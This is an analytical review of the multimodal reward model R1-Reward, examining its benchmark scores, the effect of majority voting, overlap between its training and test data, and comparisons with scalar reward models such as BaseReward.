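For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) assembled 5,211 pairs of answers in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images (visual question answering, or VQA). They paid subject experts $250 an hour to label the longer answers. For the knowledge and mathematics pairs, they sampled ten answers from one model and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The experts threw out about 40% of these pairs because the correct answer came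 from flawed reasoning.

R1-Reward has its largest lead here. The R1-Reward paper describes the model as best in every dimension, but with a single verdict it trailed on knowledge (74.9%, against 78.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and VQA (86.5%, against 87.2% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro). It was well ahead on mathematics (83.1%, against 76.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and coding (79.6%, against 71.3%).

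R1-Reward's most striking score is 99.6% on safety, but this probably covers only the benchmark's 508 safety pairs on social bias, not the 500 on whether a meme is hateful. Yasunaga and colleagues found that most models struggled with safety, particularly with detecting toxic content. They put Gemini 1.5 Pro at 72% overall, which implies about 76% on safety, but the R1-Reward paper lists its safety score as 94.5%. That looks like a score for bias alone, and R1-Reward's 99.6% presumably has the same scope.

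The bias pairs are also easy to master. They contain questions such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the preferred answer is always "unclear", so a model that learns this one rule gets them all right.

R1-Reward's 82.2% is the unweighted average of seven columns, two of them for reasoning, not the share of pairs it judged correctly. The other models' totals in the paper use the same formula, so the comparison is fair. The safety column accounts for very little of R1-Reward's lead over Gemini, but almost four of the ten points over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

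#### MM-RLHF-RewardBench

The third benchmark is the 170-pair test set from the MM-RLHF project. Zhang and colleagues drew ten examples from each category of their dataset and formed pairs from the several ranked answers to each example. Accuracy is the share of pairs a model judges correctly, and the stricter Acc+ is the share of questions for which it judges every pair correctly.

With so few pairs, counts are easier to read than percentages. R1-Reward got 137 pairs right with a single verdict and 147 with voting, compared with 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 139 or 140 for MM-RLHF-Reward. The Acc+ scores fit a total of 46 questions, of which R1-Reward got 25 completely right with a single verdict and 31 with 15 votes, compared with 29 for MM-RLHF-Reward and 30 for Claude. Sampling error is about five verdicts for a model near 80%, and probably more because pairs from the same question aren't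 independent. The benchmark can't separate these models, and R1-Reward leads on it only with voting.

R1-Reward did worst on video, where it judged 18 of 25 pairs correctly, while MM-RLHF-Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward each judged 22 correctly. This may be because its training data apparently lacked video, though a difference of four pairs could also be due to chance.

### Majority voting

For the voting scores, Zhang and colleagues had the model judge each pair up to 15 times, at temperature 1.0 so that its reasoning varied, and took the more frequent verdict. Most of the gain came within the first five votes. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, going from five votes to 15 tripled the computation and raised the number of correct verdicts from 145 to 147.

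Voting improves accuracy on a pair only if the model judges that pair correctly more than half the time. The majority of 15 independent verdicts is right about 79% of the time if each verdict has a 60% chance of being right, but only 21% of the time if each has a 40% chance. If R1-Reward had the same 72% chance of being right on every pair in VL-RewardBench, 15 independent votes would raise its accuracy to about 97%. Its accuracy with voting was 76.46%, so it repeats most of its errors when it judges the same pair again.

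The gain is still notable, because voting often fails on this benchmark. Li and colleagues found that going from one vote to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6. Both models were wrong on more than half of the pairs, so voting tended to reinforce their mistakes. GPT-4o, which was right more often, gained about 2 points from seven votes.

The R1-Reward paper takes its VL-RewardBench scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Li and colleagues' main results, which use five votes with the answers in random order each time. R1-Reward is compared with them using a single verdict, so the comparison is, if anything, unfavourable to R1-Reward.

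The R1-Reward paper attributes gains of 3.5% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, 13.5% on VL-RewardBench and 14.6% on Multimodal RewardBench to five votes, but the Hugging Face release page attributes the same gains to 15. The paper is probably right, because the five-vote score on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, 85.3%, is about 3.6% above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, while the 15-vote score is 5.0% above it. On Multimodal RewardBench, the 15-vote score would be a gain of 15.9%, above the reported 14.6%.

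Zhang and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 verdicts was correct for nearly 100% of pairs. This is not evidence for their conclusion that the model has the potential to classify every pair perfectly, because there are only two possible verdicts, and 15 coin tosses would include the right one 99.997% of the time. Even a model with a 20% chance of being right on a pair would produce the right verdict at least once in 15 tries 96% of the time.

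### Overlap between training and test data

Zhang and colleagues blame MM-RLHF-Reward's weak result on VL-RewardBench on its training data, which closely match MM-RLHF-RewardBench. But R1-Reward trained on the same dataset. The paper describes using all of MM-RLHF's instances, and MM-RLHF-RewardBench is a sample from MM-RLHF. The 170 test pairs may have been absent from the released training data, but R1-Reward would still have had the same advantage as MM-RLHF-Reward of familiar questions and annotators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched both models on MM-RLHF-RewardBench with no known training on MM-RLHF.

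VL-RewardBench also shares sources with R1-Reward's training data. Its 932 general and hallucination pairs come from five datasets: VLFeedback, WildVision, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. R1-Reward trained on samples from all of these except RLHF-V. The team used 100,000 of the 182,627 pairs available in the four, or about 55%. If they sampled evenly and removed no benchmark pairs, roughly half of the test pairs from those four datasets were also in the training data. When building the benchmark, Li and colleagues discarded pairs with wrong labels instead of correcting them, so a label memorised in training would also be correct on the test.

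The results are consistent with R1-Reward getting some benefit from this overlap. On the 932 pairs from existing datasets, R1-Reward got about 74% right and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 68%. On the 318 reasoning pairs, which were new, R1-Reward got 206 right, Gemini 204 and GPT-4o 224. Nearly all of R1-Reward's lead over Gemini comes from the part of the benchmark that shares sources with its training data. Memorisation could explain this, but training on many examples of hallucination could also teach a model to recognise new ones. A score on the test pairs that were definitely not in the training data would help to settle this.

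Such overlap has happened before with text-only reward models. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* reports that a preference dataset from the Skywork team accidentally overlapped with RewardBench, a text benchmark where Skywork had ranked first. The team then released a second version of the dataset without the samples that shared long word sequences with the benchmark. A check for R1-Reward would also need to compare images, since a question like "Describe this image in detail" can appear with thousands of different pictures.

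Of the three benchmarks, Multimodal RewardBench overlaps least with R1-Reward's training data. None of its named sources is among the training datasets, and Zhang and colleagues describe the overlap as minimal. R1-Reward could still have learned which model's style usually wins, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote answers for both MM-RLHF and this benchmark. That would not help with the mathematics pairs, where the same model wrote both answers. R1-Reward leads by almost 7 points on those pairs, which is better evidence of improved judgement than its scores on the other two benchmarks.

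## Does the gain come from reinforcement learning, and does it beat a simpler reward model?

Reinforcement learning made R1-Reward a better judge, but it was not clearly the best use of the 200,000 preference pairs. A scalar reward model trained on the same pairs later scored higher on VL-RewardBench, though much lower on Multimodal RewardBench.

### What each part of the training added

Zhang and colleagues scored several versions of the model on VL-RewardBench.

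| Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 59.92 | 72.27 | 60.01 | 64.80 |
| StableReinforce without pre-CLIP | 62.06 | 77.44 | 61.23 | 67.36 |
| StableReinforce without the advantage filter | 63.43 | 77.45 | 62.38 | 68.96 |
| Full StableReinforce | 63.84 | 85.71 | 64.78 | 71.92 |
| Plain Reinforce++ | – | – | – | Collapsed |

Reinforcement learning raised the cold-start model's accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, or 89 more correct verdicts on the 1,247 pairs in the released benchmark. Leaving out pre-CLIP reduced that gain by 57 verdicts, and leaving out the advantage filter reduced it by 37. Each version has only one score, so a second training run might not reproduce the difference between those two reductions.

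These results don't show how much StableReinforce improves on another stable algorithm, such as GRPO. Plain Reinforce++ has no score because it collapsed, although a checkpoint from before step 150 would have shown its accuracy up to that point. Zhang and colleagues also don't report accuracy for training without the consistency reward.

The score on hallucination improved by 13.4 points, compared with 3.9 on general requests and 4.8 on reasoning. Some of the hallucination gain may be memorisation, since the benchmark shares sources with R1-Reward's training data.

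The gain on Multimodal RewardBench is harder to attribute to overlap with the training data, because the benchmark shares few sources with it. *BaseReward* reports a score of 72.5% for the cold-start model on this benchmark, so reinforcement learning added 9.7 points. Every area improved, with gains ranging from 2.7 points on questions about images to 22.2 on coding.

The cold start seems to have brought the model to about the level of its teacher, GPT-4o, which wrote the example reasoning. GPT-4o scores 65.8% on VL-RewardBench and 70.8% on Multimodal RewardBench, close to the cold-start model on both. Reinforcement learning could take the model further because it uses the preference labels directly, including those GPT-4o disagreed with. But simpler models can learn from the labels too, so comparing against them is a better test of whether reinforcement learning was worthwhile.

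### The same pairs without written reasoning

*BaseReward* came out in September 2025, four months after R1-Reward, and also appeared at ICLR 2026. It trained several simpler models on R1-Reward's 200,000 pairs, starting from the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These included a scalar model and a generative model that writes only "1" or "2", a design from ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL.

The table gives macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench (the unweighted mean of its three categories) and the mean of seven areas on Multimodal RewardBench. The last column, calculated from the published area scores, leaves out safety.

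| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Without safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6 | 64.5 | 68.1 |
| Generative, one digit | 73.1 | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| R1-Reward, cold start only | 64.1 | 72.5 | 68.6 |
| R1-Reward | 71.4 | 82.2 | 79.3 |

On VL-RewardBench, the model trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning scored 9 points lower than the one trained to write a single digit without reasoning. Reinforcement learning recovered most of that loss, but the single-digit model still scored higher.

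The results on Multimodal RewardBench are very different. Excluding safety, the three supervised models score within half a point of each other, whatever form their output takes, and R1-Reward scores about 11 points higher. This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning taught R1-Reward something that ordinary training on the same pairs did not. However, R1-Reward's score of 82.2 is self-reported, and later comparisons such as *MSRL* copied the reported scores instead of running the model again.

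### Two scalar models, 20 points apart

Zhang and colleagues had also trained a scalar model on these pairs, and it did much worse. On VL-RewardBench, its overall accuracy was 56.41% and its macro accuracy was 53.8%, while the *BaseReward* team's version reached 76.5% and 75.6%. The two models had the same base model and training data, and both used a two-layer score head.

The design of the head can't explain the gap, because even the worst of the seven heads *BaseReward* tested scored almost 13 points above the earlier model. That head had four layers and scored 69.1% overall. A single linear layer scored 71.2%, and two layers with a SiLU activation function scored 76.5%.

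Training settings are a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues don't give the learning rate or the number of passes for their scalar model, and a poor choice of either could have left it undertrained. An error in the code is also possible. The 56.41% is questionable too, because the model's category scores (56.71, 56.03 and 48.67) average to about 54% overall if reasoning makes up a quarter of the pairs.

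The original baseline was too weak to support the claim that reinforcement learning greatly outperforms a scalar model on the same data. The newer result probably overstates the scalar model's accuracy somewhat, since its developers used the benchmark itself to choose the best of seven heads. With a plain linear head, the scalar model's overall accuracy is 71.2%, close to R1-Reward's 71.92%.

*MSRL* also found no consistent winner between scalar and generative reward models trained on the same multimodal data. On VL-RewardBench, the scalar model led by 0.7 points at 4 billion parameters, and the generative model led by 2.3 points at 8 billion.

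#### Does it help to see both answers?

Zhang and colleagues explained their scalar model's poor score differently, suggesting that R1-Reward benefits from comparing the two answers directly, while a scalar model scores each one alone. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, tested this idea without written reasoning. They put all the candidate answers into one input, separated by markers, and trained a scalar model to score them together, so each answer's score could depend on the answers before it.

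With Molmo2-4B as the base model, scoring answers together raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the average rose only from 63.0% to 65.1%, and accuracy fell on all three benchmarks that R1-Reward used. Scoring answers together can therefore help, but the benefit depends on the base model and doesn't require reasoning or reinforcement learning.

### Safety and coding

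R1-Reward's largest leads over the scalar model are in safety (99.6% against 42.9%) and coding (79.6% against 49.3%). *BaseReward* attributes these leads mainly to knowledge the base model already had, and expects a scalar model to catch up if its training data cover these areas.

The explanation fits the safety results well. The untrained base model, asked for a single digit, already scored 77.6%, so scalar training on the 200,000 pairs made it worse. Scalar training on other data avoided this drop. A model trained on MMPR, a set of 2 million multimodal pairs, scored 97.7%, and one trained on the text-only Tulu-3 data scored 94.7%.

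The safety score is also narrow, probably covering only social bias. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) reports 4,711 pairs in the released benchmark, 500 fewer than in the original, which had 500 hateful-meme pairs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety part of the benchmark as sensitive to answer length. One of that paper's models, which had learned to rely on length and style, scored 22.4% on it. The scalar model may have learned a similar shortcut.

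The explanation is less convincing for coding. The untrained model scored 59.6%, so existing knowledge accounts for only part of R1-Reward's 79.6%. *BaseReward* reports that no dataset substantially improved a scalar model's coding score, and attributes this to the lack of coding pairs in its training data. But R1-Reward learned from the same 200,000 pairs as the scalar model in this comparison. Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning therefore seems to have helped it check code, although the score needs an independent test.

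### BaseReward with 14 times the data

The final BaseReward is a scalar model trained on about 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets, including more than half a million text-only pairs and R1-Reward's 200,000. The team used 64 Nvidia H100 chips, while R1-Reward used four H800s.

| Benchmark | R1-Reward, one verdict | R1-Reward, 15 votes | BaseReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall accuracy | 71.92 | 76.46 | 82.16 |
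| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, accuracy | 80.59 | 86.47 | 91.76 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2 | 83.3 | 72.8 |

BaseReward beats R1-Reward on two benchmarks, even when R1-Reward uses 15 votes. On Multimodal RewardBench, BaseReward is still far behind, scoring 50.3% on coding and 81.5% on safety.

The extra data helped less with reasoning than the published scores suggest. *BaseReward* lists 68.55% for general requests and 81.82% for reasoning, but the overall accuracy of 82.16% is possible only if those two scores are swapped. With the scores swapped, the model judged 218 of the 318 reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 206 for R1-Reward. The scalar model trained on only 200,000 pairs also got about 218 right.

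Most of the improvement from the extra data was in the hallucination score, which rose from 78.4% to 92.2%. A scalar model trained on RLAIF-V alone, without reasoning or reinforcement learning, scored 92.4%. The benchmark drew some of its pairs from RLAIF-V, so BaseReward's lead may be partly due to memorisation.

R1-Reward still has the practical advantages of readable reasoning and voting, but combining different scalar models can give a similar benefit to voting. Two versions of BaseReward together scored 84.41% on VL-RewardBench.

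### Training another model with each

*BaseReward* also used both reward models to train a chat model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by GRPO. The chat model wrote eight answers to each prompt. BaseReward scored each answer separately. R1-Reward judged every ordered pair, which took 56 written comparisons, and each answer's reward was the sum of its results against the other seven. For 256 prompts, R1-Reward wrote 14,336 judgements, compared with 2,048 scores from BaseReward. The paper reports that training with R1-Reward spent much of its time waiting for rewards, but gives no timings.

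The prompts had known answers, so the team could also try a rule that gave a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A combined method also gave 1 for an exact match, but otherwise used BaseReward's score, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

| Test | Before training | R1-Reward | BaseReward | Exact match | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 43.1 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
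| MMBench (general) | 77.7 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| MMStar (general) | 54.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 45.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 45.7 | 48.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, reasoning | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| V* (perception) | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-Wild (conversation) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 85.0 |
| WildVision (conversation) | 48.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 46.4 | 54.0 |
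| MathVista (mathematics) | 61.8 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 63.1 | 64.3 |

BaseReward leads R1-Reward on seven of the nine tests, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, and is slightly behind on MMBench and MathVista, though its paper describes it as superior on every test. Its average lead across all nine is 0.8 points. Most of the individual gaps are too small to mean much without repeated runs. The largest are in conversation, where no simple rule can replace a reward model.

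Adding the exact-match rule to BaseReward raised the average score by 1.1 points, more than replacing R1-Reward with BaseReward did. The team did not test the rule with R1-Reward, which might have gained as much from it. On MathVista, the chat model scored slightly lower after training with either reward model alone.

This experiment helps someone choose between the two finished models, and BaseReward is the better choice for this kind of training because it needs much less compute. It is weaker evidence for comparing the two designs, because BaseReward was trained on 14 times as many preference pairs. The tests also left out coding and safety, where R1-Reward has its largest leads.

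A higher benchmark score would not have settled which reward model is better either. Li, Fan and colleagues used several reward models to pick the best of a chat model's answers, and found that benchmark rank did not predict which would be most useful. They then retrained one of the reward models on the chat model's own mistakes, and the retrained model reduced hallucinations in image captions even though its scores on reward benchmarks fell.

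### Sensitivity to prompts and answer order

*BaseReward* also reports that R1-Reward is highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the order of the two answers, but gives no measurements. The balanced answer positions in R1-Reward's training data discourage a general preference for one position, but a model can still change its verdict on a particular pair when the answers are swapped.

Similar text-only models have this problem. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that changing the order moved the score of the reasoning reward model RRM-7B by 46.2 points on an instruction-following test. RM-R1-7B, which resembles R1-Reward more closely, moved by 11.9 points on another test. These results make the report about R1-Reward plausible but can't show how large the effect is in that model.

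Judging each pair in both orders would reveal the unstable verdicts but take twice the compute. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't affect its verdicts. *MJ1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a multimodal judge, giving it extra reward when it reaches the correct verdict in both orders. R1-Reward's consistency reward only checks whether the reasoning agrees with the verdict, not whether the verdict stays the same when the order is swapped.

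Sensitivity to prompts also makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Yang and colleagues report a macro accuracy of 66.7% on VL-RewardBench for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no training as a judge. *BaseReward* reports a score of 53.1% for an untrained generative judge, apparently the same model with a different prompt.

### Later models and tests

The *MSRL* model, which learns mainly from text, starts with supervised training on 40,000 reasoning examples, followed by GRPO on 400,000 text-only preference pairs. It then trains on 20,000 multimodal pairs in which captions replace the images and videos. Next, it learns to reproduce its caption-based reasoning when given the actual images. The last stage is reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs that include the images and videos.

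An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a macro accuracy of 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for a generative model trained only on the multimodal data. (The abstract of the CVPR version of *MSRL* gives 74.8% and 68.5%.) The score dropped to 68.8% without the initial text training and to 72.6% without the final stage, which is still slightly above R1-Reward's 71.4%. The base models differ, but the result suggests that much of the skill of judging answers doesn't depend on images.

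*MSRL* reports a win over R1-Reward on Multimodal RewardBench, 80.5% to 80.0%, but R1-Reward's score appears to be wrong. *MSRL* lists it at 58.8% for the general and reasoning areas combined, while the four scores in R1-Reward's own paper average 78.6%. Recalculating the overall score with 78.6% and the same formula gives R1-Reward 84.9%, more than 4 points ahead.

*Rationale Matters* (2026) presents Proxy-GRM, a model that writes its own evaluation criteria before judging. It beat R1-Reward on both benchmarks, scoring 75.22% overall on VL-RewardBench and 85.6% on Multimodal RewardBench. The version with only supervised training also beat all earlier models on Multimodal RewardBench, so a model can reach scores like R1-Reward's on that benchmark without reinforcement learning.

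Yang and colleagues provide the most useful independent test, because they ran R1-Reward on three newer benchmarks. In two of these, the model must pick the best of four answers, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | MR²Bench-Image (best of 4) | VideoRewardBench (pairs) | MR²Bench-Video (best of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R1-Reward's base model | 52.5 | 55.3 | 44.4 |
| R1-Reward | 58.8 | 61.2 | 44.9 |
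| Qwen3-VL-4B, no reward training | 60.8 | 64.9 | 47.9 |
| Yang and colleagues' scalar model, 4B | 62.5 | 66.3 | 50.7 |

R1-Reward improved on its base model by about 6 points on the first two benchmarks, which suggests that what it learned in training carries over to new questions. The improvement on MR²Bench-Video was only half a point. Yang and colleagues' scalar model did better on all three with fewer parameters, and it scores four answers in one pass.

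Some general-purpose models also outscore R1-Reward. Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer and smaller model from the same family as R1-Reward's base, beat it on all three benchmarks with no reward training. In *MSRL*'s results, Gemini 3 Pro also beat R1-Reward, scoring 73.4% on VL-RewardBench and 91.1% on Multimodal RewardBench.
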